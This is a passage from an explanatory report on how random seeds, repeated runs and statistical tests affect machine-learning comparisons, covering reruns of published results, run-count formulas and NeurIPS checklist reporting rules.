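In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured how much averaging over repeated splits helps. They used the sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally steady result. An older approximation by Nadeau and Bengio suggests that additional splits soon add little. If each test set contains 20% of the data, the variance of the average can never fall below 20% of the variance of a single split, and five splits already bring it within a factor of two of that minimum.

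Eve and colleagues found that further splits kept helping. On real data from tissue images and language tasks, using 20 splits was equivalent to having a test set up to about 11 times larger. With the largest of these gains, the X-ray team's 500 test images would be equivalent to about 5,500, and the error would fall from 1.6 points to about 0.5. In simulations with 200 splits, the gain ranged from about 5 times for ridge regression, a simple linear method, to 15 times for a more flexible one. These figures include only the noise from the test cases, so variation between the trained models would add to the error.

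The splits overlap, and so the ordinary standard error s/√K for K splits is too small. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation leads to a simple correction:

standard error ≈ s × √(1/K + n_test/n_train)

With 500 images for testing and 4,500 for training and validation, the corrected standard error is about 25% larger than the ordinary one after five splits and 80% larger after 20. The correction is only a rough guide, because there is a proof that no estimate of the usual kind is right in every case.

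Repeated cross-validation measures how a training procedure performs on average, so it is more useful to researchers comparing methods than to a hospital that has already chosen one finished model. Its main drawback is the computation required, because 20 splits mean training each method 20 times. Eve and colleagues offer a way to predict from the first few splits whether more are worthwhile. Many applied datasets are small enough to make repeated training practical, yet fewer than 14% of the 10,963 machine-learning studies in health care that earlier reviewers had examined reportedly used cross-validation.

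### Summaries for a handful of runs

A single failed run can lower a mean substantially. If B's run with seed 10 had collapsed to 60.0% instead of scoring 83.8%, the mean would have dropped from 85.1% to 80.3%. The interquartile mean, popular in reinforcement learning, reduces this effect by averaging only the middle half of the scores. With five runs, a common version leaves out the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three. For B this gives 85.2% whether the run with seed 10 scored 83.8% or 60.0%.

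The interquartile mean is stable, but it does not show when a method fails in one run out of five, which is a serious defect. Such failures occurred in the collection of 1,000 image classifiers, where the worst tenth scored at least 2 points below the median and the worst classifier was 8 points below it. A paper should therefore report the number of failed runs alongside any robust summary. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write down before the experiment which faults, such as a crashed machine, justify leaving out a run, and never to leave one out because of its score.

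Bootstrap resampling gives an interval without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. For B, a program repeatedly draws five scores from the original five, allowing repeats, and averages each draw. The middle 95% of these means run from 84.3 to 85.9, compared with 83.8 to 86.4 from the t formula.

The bootstrap interval is narrower and overconfident because five scores cannot represent the extremes that more runs would produce. Krishnamachari prefers the t formula for fewer than about eight runs. Knopov and Shvai tested a more elaborate bootstrap, which resamples both runs and test items. With two runs per method and large variation between seeds, its 95% intervals contained the true difference 73% to 91% of the time, depending on how similarly the models scored the same items. With five to eight runs, most of the shortfall disappeared. When there are so few runs, a paper can print every score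 so that readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a true difference of Δ between two methods that both have a standard deviation of σ. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). A test at the usual 5% level reports a difference when the observed one exceeds z₁ = 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, a rate known as its power, the true difference has to lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So

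Δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n), and therefore n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²

Averaging the variances of A and B gives a σ of 0.98 points. To detect a difference of 0.6 points, the team needs about 42 runs of each classifier, or 84 in total. If it can create genuine pairs of runs with a correlation of r, it needs about 42 × (1 − r) pairs, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the requirement to 21 pairs.

Verma uses the same formula for reinforcement learning, where training is much less stable. In those experiments the standard deviation between seeds was about 5 points, and detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points required 16, 44 and 99 seeds per method.

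| True difference (points) | Runs of each method, X-ray study (σ = 0.98) | Runs of each method, Verma's experiments (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42 | 1,091 |
| 1 | 15 | 393 |
| 2 | about 5 | 99 |
| 3 | fewer than 5 | 44 |
| 5 | fewer than 5 | 16 |

Halving the difference or doubling σ quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in the field rest on too few runs to support them. (According to one caption in the guide, a 5-point gain is defensible with three seeds, but this contradicts the guide's formula and the table above the caption.) Making training or testing steadier can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model with a third of the standard deviation needed about 6 or 7 seeds instead of 56.

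The σ in the formula has to come from separate training runs, not from the variation in score during one run or the error from the test set. Even a proper estimate is imprecise with only five runs of each method. The 95% range for the true variance extends from about half the estimate to 3.7 times the estimate, so a calculated requirement of 42 runs becomes a range of 19 to about 150.

The choice of Δ matters just as much. A team should use the smallest difference that would change a decision, not the difference it observed. If a lead of less than 2 points would never persuade a hospital to switch classifiers, there is little reason to do 84 runs to establish a lead of 0.6. The team also has to fix n in advance, because adding runs until the difference becomes significant greatly raises the chance of a false positive.

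Bouthillier and colleagues suggest judging a method by how often it wins. They would accept that B is better than A if the data rule out a 50% win rate for B and are compatible with a rate of at least 75%. They calculate that detecting a method with a true win rate of 75%, with a 5% risk of missing it, takes at least 29 runs of each method. In the five X-ray runs, B wins three of the five same-seed comparisons, or 17 of 25 (68%) if every run of B is compared with every run of A.

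In their simulations, comparing one run of each method produced false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real improvements. Averaging 50 runs but accepting only differences at least as large as those typical of published advances missed about 90%. Their own test kept false alarms near 5% and missed about 30%.

### Claiming that two methods perform equally well

Authors often write that a method that uses fewer resources performs "on par" with an established one because a test found no significant difference. This does not follow, because a test with two or three runs will rarely detect a difference even when one exists. The X-ray interval includes both zero and a 2-point lead for B.

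In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that methods A and B differ by at least some margin, δ. Before the experiment, the researchers choose δ so that any smaller difference would have no practical importance. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that B is worse by δ or more and one against the possibility that it is better by δ or more. If both tests reject, they can declare the methods equivalent within that margin. They can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate.

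For the X-ray study, the 90% interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.7 points, so the team could not declare A and B equivalent with a margin of 1 point. It could with a margin of 2 points, but only if it had chosen that margin before seeing the scores. If the team only wanted to make the one-sided claim that B is no more than 1 point worse than A, the interval from −0.8 to 2.0 would support it, again provided the team had chosen the margin beforehand.

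Knopov and Shvai derive the number of runs that such a test needs. If the methods really are identical, 80% power requires at least

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)²σ²/δ²

For the X-ray study with a margin of 1 point, the formula gives 17 runs of each classifier, and the number rises if B's true lead is not exactly zero. They advise at least five runs of each method even when the formula gives fewer.

They developed the method after one of them compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The AUC scores differed by only 0.006, but the test could not establish equivalence within 0.01. They calculated that even if the two training methods had been identical, a study with two runs of each would have established equivalence only about 3% of the time. The study needed 12 runs of each if the methods were identical, or about 42 if the true difference was the observed 0.006. These counts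 are uncertain because they rest on a spread estimated from four runs.

On some tasks, showing that two methods are equivalent within a narrow margin takes too many runs to be practical. For RTE, where scores vary by 6 points between runs, a 1-point margin would take 636 runs of each method, and even a 5-point margin would take 27. But on the small photographs, ten matched pairs of runs were enough to show that two common training algorithms perform within 1 point of each other. When Knopov and Shvai used only two of those pairs at a time, the test showed equivalence in no more than 4% of cases.

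A pilot study can supply an estimate of the missing σ, but the estimate may be too low. In a test on the 1,000 image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai ran pilots with five runs of each method, put the estimated spread into the formula, and then did the main experiment with fresh runs. They aimed for 80% power but got 60% to 66%, because two-thirds of the pilots had underestimated the number of runs needed. Using a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised the power to about 80% but required about 50% more runs.

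### When a second run is unaffordable

Training a large model even once can use up a research group's budget. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, propose a way to train language models on computers with slow or uneven connections. They report a single run for each setting and answer "No" to the NeurIPS checklist question about error bars, explaining that repeated runs are often prohibitively expensive in this field. As a partial substitute, they test whether the same trends appear with different model sizes, numbers of computers and connection patterns.

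Consistent results across settings are evidence of which method is better. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win six out of six independent comparisons less than 2% of the time. But comparisons that share data, code and perhaps a seed are not fully independent, and a consistent trend does not provide an error bar for any particular gap.

A team can often estimate σ from smaller models, shorter training or somebody else's published runs. With one run of each method, a difference has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ, before chance in training becomes an unlikely explanation. At the X-ray study's σ of 0.98, that threshold is 2.7 points, so the original lead of 1.8 points was below it. An estimate of σ from other runs gives only a rough threshold, because smaller models may be more or less stable than large ones, and repeating only the last stage of training misses the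 variation from earlier stages.

Verma accepts a single seed for measurements that average over many prompts or repeated timings, such as the speed of a finished model, because the spread within one run then limits the error in the average. This does not apply to a 2-point gain from training, because we cannot tell from one run, however much data it produces, how another would have turned out.

Authors who can afford only one run can still report:

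- that the result comes from one run of each method, and the seed of each
- the confidence interval that comes from the test set, which requires no retraining
- the number of test cases on which the two methods disagree, and which method was right
- how many earlier runs and settings they tried, including failures
- any borrowed estimate of the spread, and where it came from

Researchers can also word the claim to fit the evidence. They can accurately write "In one run of each, B scored 1.8 points higher" instead of "B outperforms A", which is a claim about runs that nobody has done.

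## How results from several seeds change conclusions

Since 2017, several research teams have rerun published systems or standard set-ups with many seeds, which earlier studies had not done, to check whether the original conclusions held. Some rankings reversed, but in other cases a single run would have been enough.

### Early reruns, 2017 to 2021

The case most like that of classifiers A and B comes from language processing, where two teams had each published a program that finds names in text. Both teams used F1, a score that is high only if the program finds most of the true names and most of the names it marks are correct. Ma and Hovy reported 91.21% for their program, against 90.94% for Lample and colleagues' program, and concluded that theirs was significantly better. Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran both programs in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, changing only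 the seed.

| Program | Published F1 (%) | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The ranking reversed, and the difference between the two sets of scores was statistically significant. None of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's program reached their published score of 91.21%, so something besides the seed probably differed. The two programs differ mainly in how they process the letters of each word. When Reimers and Gurevych kept everything else the same, the two ways of processing letters did about equally well at finding names. The reversed ranking therefore applies only to these two programs and doesn't show that either way of processing letters is better.

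Keeping the run with the best validation score would not have solved the problem. For Lample and colleagues' program, validation and test scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23. The run with the best validation score got 90.31% on the test set, while the run with the second-best validation score got 91.00%.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is less stable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A statistical test found a clear difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways and the paper presents only one, so the example shows that a false difference can occur but not how often. *GEP-PG* (2018) tested larger groups. It took 40 runs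 of another algorithm and drew two sets of 20 from them 1,000 times. On a simple car-control task, one test never found a false difference and another found one in at most 5.1% of draws, about the rate expected from a 95% interval.

Groups of 20 runs were rare at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some papers averaged only their best runs. A few runs can still reveal large differences between algorithms. On the running task, the 95% interval for the average reward was 3,664 to 6,574 for the best of four algorithms and 999 to 1,464 for the worst. The intervals of the top three overlapped, so their order was uncertain.

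Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, searched for the seeds that gave the highest and lowest accuracy in image classification. He trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run, and accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, he trained three pretrained networks further with 50 seeds each and found gaps of 0.37 to 0.46 points. He rounds these to 0.5 points, a difference he says vision researchers widely consider significant. The ImageNet gaps probably understate the effect of the seed, because all the runs of each network started from the same weights except in the last layer. The CIFAR-10 network was only about as accurate as the best systems of 2016, and Picard accepts that better training might reduce the variation.

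The gap between the best and worst scores also depends on how many seeds a researcher tries. The 10,000 scores had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with that spread would typically have a gap of about 1.8 points. The best and worst seeds were therefore the result of ordinary variation across a very large number of runs, and two runs chosen at random would differ by only about 0.26 points on average. Picard argues that computer vision researchers collectively search through many seeds in the same way, though unintentionally. The field's main conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and researchers who keep adjusting a model also keep drawing new random numbers. If reviewers prefer the highest scores, published results will tend to be too high.

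### Language models on mathematics tests

Many developers have reported that further training makes a language model better at mathematics. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked such reports for small open models. They did not retrain the models; their seeds controlled how the program sampled answers.

One study ran nine models 20 times each. On AIME 2024, a test of 30 competition questions, scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points, and one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper describes spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but the upper figures are more likely gaps between the highest and lowest runs, because the expected standard deviation for 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points.

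Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under the same conditions, using ten seeds for each small test. Some of their results follow, as averages with standard deviations across the ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
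| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the reruns found no significant improvement. Lucky sampling is unlikely to explain the difference, because the developers averaged 32 answers per question. They may instead have compared their models with a starting model tested under different conditions. In the reruns, changing the temperature alone could shift a score by up to 15 points, and using a different computer cluster could shift it by up to 8.

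The results for other models are less clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly, noting that the other models' gains lie within the range of the starting model's single runs. But an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run, so that range is too wide for judging differences between averages. FastCuRL leads by 7.6 points on the 2024 questions, with a standard error of 2.0, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the lead. However, there are only 30 of those questions, and the lead falls to 4.7 points on the 2025 test.

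The reruns also confirmed some large gains. OpenThinker, which its developers trained on worked solutions from a larger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, against 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. The reruns tested released models, each from a single training run, so we cannot tell from them whether the same training recipe would work as well a second time.

Averaging over several tests makes scores steadier. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three evaluation seeds for each model, with eight answers per question. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on a single competition test, but its average over four tests stayed between 34.0% and 35.3%. Five runs of one small test may not be enough for a stable score. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs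 on AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, can give different results.

The seed may hardly matter on a test that separates models widely. *DERELAB* (2026) tested eight models on 20 sets of reasoning questions, each generated from a different seed. Over 94% of the variance in accuracy was common to all the sets, and the choice of seed did not systematically change the ranking. The agreement is high partly because the models and test conditions differ so much, and the check covered only easy questions. It is therefore weak evidence about two closely matched models.

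### Fine-tuning and failed runs

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large (trained the ready-made model further) on each of 13 tasks, using five seeds per task. The spread across seeds, which they label "VAR" but define with the formula for a standard deviation, ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.22 on another.

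RTE, a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, had the largest spread. It belongs to two collections of tasks, so Zhou and colleagues ran two sets of five runs on it. One set averaged 84.0%, and the other averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.22. The second result could come from three runs at about 84.5% and two at about 47%, which is close to guessing. If that is what happened, the spread comes from failed runs, and the average of 69.6% is far from the score of any single run.

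An almost constant average can hide changes in individual answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, yet two models with different seeds disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On WiC, another language task, they disagreed on 21%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. In a hospital, retraining a classifier could therefore leave its accuracy unchanged but give one patient in 20 a different result. (The paper's own example, a task called MRPC, contains an error. Two models that are each right on about 90% of items must both be right on at least 80%, not the 52% in the table.)

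Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, used 100 seeds for each of nine kinds of model on up to three text tasks. Three of the four older methods, including logistic regression, gave the same scores with every seed, and the fourth, random forests, varied by less than a point in accuracy. Most of the five transformers varied much more, and the standard deviation of F1 exceeded 7.5 points in eight of the 11 combinations of transformer and task.

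They also estimated the error from the choice of test items by resampling one set of test results for each model. On BoolQ, the two methods give very different results for the same models. The figures below are accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Model | One set of results, resampled test items | Average of 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60 ± 1.4 | 64 ± 4.0 |
| RoBERTa | 77 ± 1.0 | 64 ± 6.0 |
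| XLNet | 71 ± 1.1 | 61 ± 2.2 |
| BART | 60 ± 1.4 | 70 ± 10.9 |
| T5 | 69 ± 1.2 | 67 ± 1.6 |

Averaged over 100 seeds, BART scored highest, six points above RoBERTa. A single training run of each model would have put RoBERTa first and BART joint last, with small error bars that made the ranking look secure. Yuan and Zobel cite published claims, made without any mention of seeds, that one of these models beats another by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

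Many of the low scores probably come from failed training. A model that always answers "yes" on BoolQ scores about 59%, almost the same as the single results for BERT and BART. The researchers used shared settings for the transformers instead of tuning each one, which may have made failures more common. They argue that tuning amounts to choosing a seed after seeing the results, but a team can choose a safer learning rate without choosing a seed. The spread in their tables is therefore good evidence about untuned transformers, but it is probably larger than it would be for carefully tuned ones.

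Two programs for the same task can differ greatly in stability. The first digit classifier that Antunes tested gave steady results. The second, written in another programming language, had 30-run averages that ranged from 79.5% to 86.7% depending on the random-number generator, and even these differences were not statistically significant.

Some measures vary less between seeds than accuracy does. In the reruns for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied more between three seeds than with any change to the data or the training recipe. But the average length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, so one run would have been enough to establish which language the model reasons in.

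### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Picard concluded from his runs that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this idea in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) and found that, in standard image classification, a seed that does well on one set of test images does no better than average on another.

One researcher trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest, 64 passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

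Accuracy varies between runs because different runs fail on different difficult images, and failures on one image are almost independent of failures on another. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Each difficult image has its own probability of being classified correctly in any run, and a lucky run is one that happened to get more of these particular images right.

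This reasoning gives a way to separate luck on the test images from real differences between trained networks. If eᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and there are n images, then approximately

variance of test scores = variance of true accuracy + Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) / n²

If chance affected each test image independently, test accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed value was 0.149. The small excess corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan found a similar value for ImageNet.

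For a classifier with two possible answers, he derives a simpler formula. If real differences between the networks are negligible, the standard deviation between runs is about

√(error rate / 2n)

The formula assumes that the networks are calibrated as a group, so that of the images 30% of them label "pneumonia", about 30% really show it. For an X-ray classifier with 15% errors on 500 images, it gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Classifier B's five invented runs had a standard deviation of 1.04 points, so they are no evidence that any of the five trained models is better than the others.

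Jordan concludes that when runs hardly differ in true accuracy, practitioners can safely do just one per configuration. That is good advice for someone who needs one working model, but comparing two single test scores is still unreliable because each score includes chance variation. Two CIFAR-10 training methods with equal true accuracy would typically differ by about 0.2 points if each were run once. Averaging over more runs reduces that noise, even if none of the runs is truly better.

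The result also has limits, several of which Jordan found himself.

| Set-up | Standard deviation of test scores (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |

After short training, and when fine-tuning the large version of BERT, nearly all of the spread in scores across seeds reflects real differences in quality, so a team will get a better model by training several and keeping the one with the best validation score. The 1,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers that Knopov and Shvai analysed must also differ in quality, because their scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points and chance variation on a test set of 10,000 images can account for at most 0.5.

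Jordan changed only the seed and always used the same training data, so his result does not cover the choice of data split. He also studied only classification, and mainly measured average accuracy on test images similar to the training images.

### Subgroups, robustness and what happens inside a model

Scores for a subgroup vary more between runs because the group is small. Classifier B misclassified about 9% of its 400 fixed-machine images and 34% of its 100 portable ones. If Jordan's formula holds within each group, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds is 1.0 point for the fixed machine and 4.1 points for the portable one. The accuracy gap of about 25 points between the machines would remain under any reasonable change of seed. A claim that B beats A by four points on portable images would need many runs or many more images.

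Larger test sets may not remove the variation between runs if the test images differ from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and also tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches. Jordan does not know why the two differ, but the result suggests that models with equal scores at the developers' site may perform differently at a hospital with different equipment.

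The largest seed effects are in certified robustness, a worst-case measure. A classifier is certified on an image if a program can prove that no pixel change smaller than a stated size would alter its prediction. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks, each with a different seed, to classify handwritten digits. All ten were about 99.4% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points.

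The researchers then tried to certify each network on the same 100 images. At one size of pixel change, the program certified 54.3 images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 (also given as 28.8 in the text) and a gap of 83 between the best and worst network. The paper reports these figures as percentages, and each percentage point is one image.

Le and Cao compare this spread with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which run from 2.0 to 9.9 points and come without confidence intervals. Two things weaken this comparison. First, as the allowed pixel change grew from 0.006 to 0.008, the average number of certified images fell from 81.6 to 22.3, so small differences in how much change a network tolerates produce large differences in the count. Second, the ten networks had ordinary training, whereas the 11 papers are about methods for increasing certified robustness,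 which may give steadier results. It is still a valid criticism that none of the 11 papers reports its uncertainty.

On the digits, seeds that did well on some images also did well on others. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the numbers certified in each half had a correlation of at least 0.97. The choice of images cannot explain this, so Jordan's result for average accuracy does not carry over. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.83, depending on the size of the pixel change. Le and Cao conclude that a team cannot rely on a robust seed to stay robust on new images. But with ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the Mars result is inconclusive.

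A seed can also affect conclusions about how a model works. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier words. Xu switched off the heads that seemed responsible for continuing a repeated pattern and checked whether the model could still continue the pattern. As a control, he switched off randomly chosen heads in the same layers, using one seed to choose them at first and eight more later.

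| Model | Accuracy with all heads on (%) | Control, original seed (%) | Control, average of eight more seeds (%) | Range of the eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.75 to 1.95 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.85 to 15.60 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 0.65 to 28.30 |

The original seed was representative for OLMo 1B, but for Pythia 1B it gave the highest of the nine values. From that seed alone, a reader would have concluded that switching off random heads makes Pythia 1B nine times as accurate. Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect and considers one enough when the effect is small. That rule could miss a highly variable control, because a single seed for Pythia 1B might have given a value near 4%, with no sign that more seeds were needed.

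Xu also trained a much smaller language model from scratch with six seeds. All six models learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but his method picked out a different set of heads in each. In one model they were all in the first layer, and in another they were in the last two layers. A claim that a particular head does a particular job may therefore be true of only one training run.

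### When a single run is enough

How misleading a single run is depends mainly on how large the gap between methods is compared with the spread between runs. The table compares some of the gaps above with the threshold for one run of each method, which is 1.96 standard deviations of the difference. The thresholds are rough, especially where some runs failed.

| Comparison | Standard deviation of single runs (points) | Gap needed (points) | Gap in question (points) |
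|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ready-made ResNet50 (Picard) | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.5, often treated as an advance |
| Finding names in text (Reimers and Gurevych) | 0.24 and 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.27, as published |
| AIME 2024, DeepScaleR and its starting model (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 6.6 and 4.8 | 16 | 8.3, from ten-run averages |
| AIME 2024, OpenThinker and its starting model (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 6.2 and 3.2 | 14 | 18.2, from ten-run averages |
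| Certified digits (Le and Cao) | 28.9 | 80 | 2 to 10, in 11 papers |

A single run is most likely to mislead when the claimed gain is small, as many gains in machine learning are. It is also risky when the test set is small, because each item has a large effect on the score. Small training sets are less clearly a cause. Across their 13 tasks, Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between the amount of training data and the spread in results. Reinforcement learning is risky even with plenty of data, because early random choices affect the data the program later learns from. Results for subgroups, unfamiliar data and worst cases need repeated runs even when average accuracy is steady.

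Using a single run does little harm with methods such as logistic regression, where another seed gives practically the same model, although the data split still matters. A single run is also enough to show a difference as large as OpenThinker's, or to answer a yes-or-no question such as whether a model reasons in Greek. A team that has fully trained an image classifier on plenty of data and wants to use it on similar images has little to gain from searching for a better seed.

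A team cannot tell from a single run whether training is stable. A few more runs can expose frequent failures, but rare failures take many more to detect. If training collapses in two runs out of five on average, three runs will include at least one collapse 78% of the time. If it collapses in only one run out of ten, the team needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing a collapse.

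## What machine-learning conferences ask authors to report

Large machine-learning conferences usually require researchers to fill in a checklist about their data, code, computing power and error bars when they submit a paper. Reviewers see the answers, but nobody has to check them against the experiments.

### How the NeurIPS checklist grew

In 2019, NeurIPS began a reproducibility programme with a policy on submitting code, a challenge to reproduce papers and a checklist. A year later, it also required authors to discuss the effects of their work on society. The 2021 programme chairs combined the two sets of requirements. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research but more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs put the questions in the paper template so that authors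 would notice them before finishing the work. They took ideas, and sometimes exact wording, from earlier checklists and from documents such as datasheets and model cards.

The only question about chance variation in the 2021 checklist was whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. In *standard error of what now*, Benjamin Recht (2025), a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, traces the later changes. In 2023, the organisers widened the question to include other information about statistical significance. In 2024, they added a paragraph on how to calculate and label error bars, and that paragraph has hardly changed since. By July 2025, the whole checklist was 3,800 words long, about twice its original length.

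### What authors had to answer in 2026

The NeurIPS template for 2026 has 16 questions. Authors answer yes, no or N/A to each and add one or two sentences of justification. Many of the questions concern ethics, licences, human participants and the use of language models. These five matter most to a reader who wants to judge a result:

| Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Statistical significance | Error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind the main claims; which source of variation they capture, such as the data split or the initial weights; how the authors calculated them and what they assumed; whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error |
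| Training details | Data splits, hyperparameters and how the authors chose them, and the type of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), with enough in the main paper to make sense of the results |
| Computing resources | Type of processor, memory, the computing each run needed and an estimated total; whether the project used more than the reported experiments did, for example in failed attempts |
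| Data and code | Whether both are openly available, with the exact command and software environment needed to reproduce the main results; which experiments the scripts leave out |
| New datasets and models | Documentation in a structured template that covers training, licence and limitations; whether and how the authors obtained consent from people whose material they used |

Under the instructions on error bars, authors may draw a bar of one standard deviation or one standard error on each side, provided they label it. If they have not checked that their scores are normally distributed, they should report a "2-sigma error bar" instead of claiming a 96% confidence interval. A small number of runs is another good reason to avoid that claim, because with five runs, two standard errors on each side contain the true average only about 88% of the time, even if the scores are normally distributed.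 Authors should also avoid symmetrical bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

The invented X-ray team could answer the question on statistical significance: "Yes. The figures after ± are standard errors across five training runs with different seeds. All runs used the same data split and the same 500 test images." A reader would then know that the error bars exclude variation from how the data was split. But a team that had trained each classifier only once could also truthfully answer yes by giving a confidence interval based on the 500 test images. NeurIPS does not ask directly for the number of runs or the seeds, though its guidance on limitations suggests that authors consider whether they tested their method with only a few runs.

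Answers to the question about computing resources can hint at selective reporting. If the published experiments took 50 hours and the whole project took 2,000, the authors probably made many attempts before getting the published result. The reader still can't tell whether they tried many seeds or many designs.

For new datasets and models, the NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers lists the original papers on model cards and datasheets but does not require either format (NeurIPS, 2026). Papers in the datasets track must meet stricter rules on machine-readable descriptions.

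### When authors answer "no"

NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it properly, for example by explaining that error bars would take too much computation, a reason listed in the template. Cagnasso and colleagues gave this reason for their single-run experiments on language models. According to the template, reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably if the question is whether the main claims match the results or whether the paper contains the information needed to reproduce them.

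NeurIPS doesn't require authors to release code, but they must offer some way to reproduce or verify their results. A full description of a new algorithm, or access to a model on their own server, may be enough. Reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. In April 2026, the NeurIPS guidelines page listed "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer.

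The organisers' documents differ on how much the answers count. According to the template, reviewers will be asked to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. The NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers to "feel free" to use it, and adds that they need not read the supplementary material, where authors may put many of the details. The separate NeurIPS reviewing guidelines define quality and clarity without mentioning the checklist. The documents also differ on whether authors must justify their answers, which the template requires but the guidelines page makes optional.

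The answer "N/A" is ambiguous too, since the template allows it both when a question does not apply and when the information is not available. Readers had the same trouble telling which was meant when teams wrote "N/A" on their data cards. Careless answers have become riskier since 2021 because NeurIPS now publishes the checklist with every accepted paper. At first, authors could leave it out of the final version.

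### How AAAI and ACL Rolling Review differ

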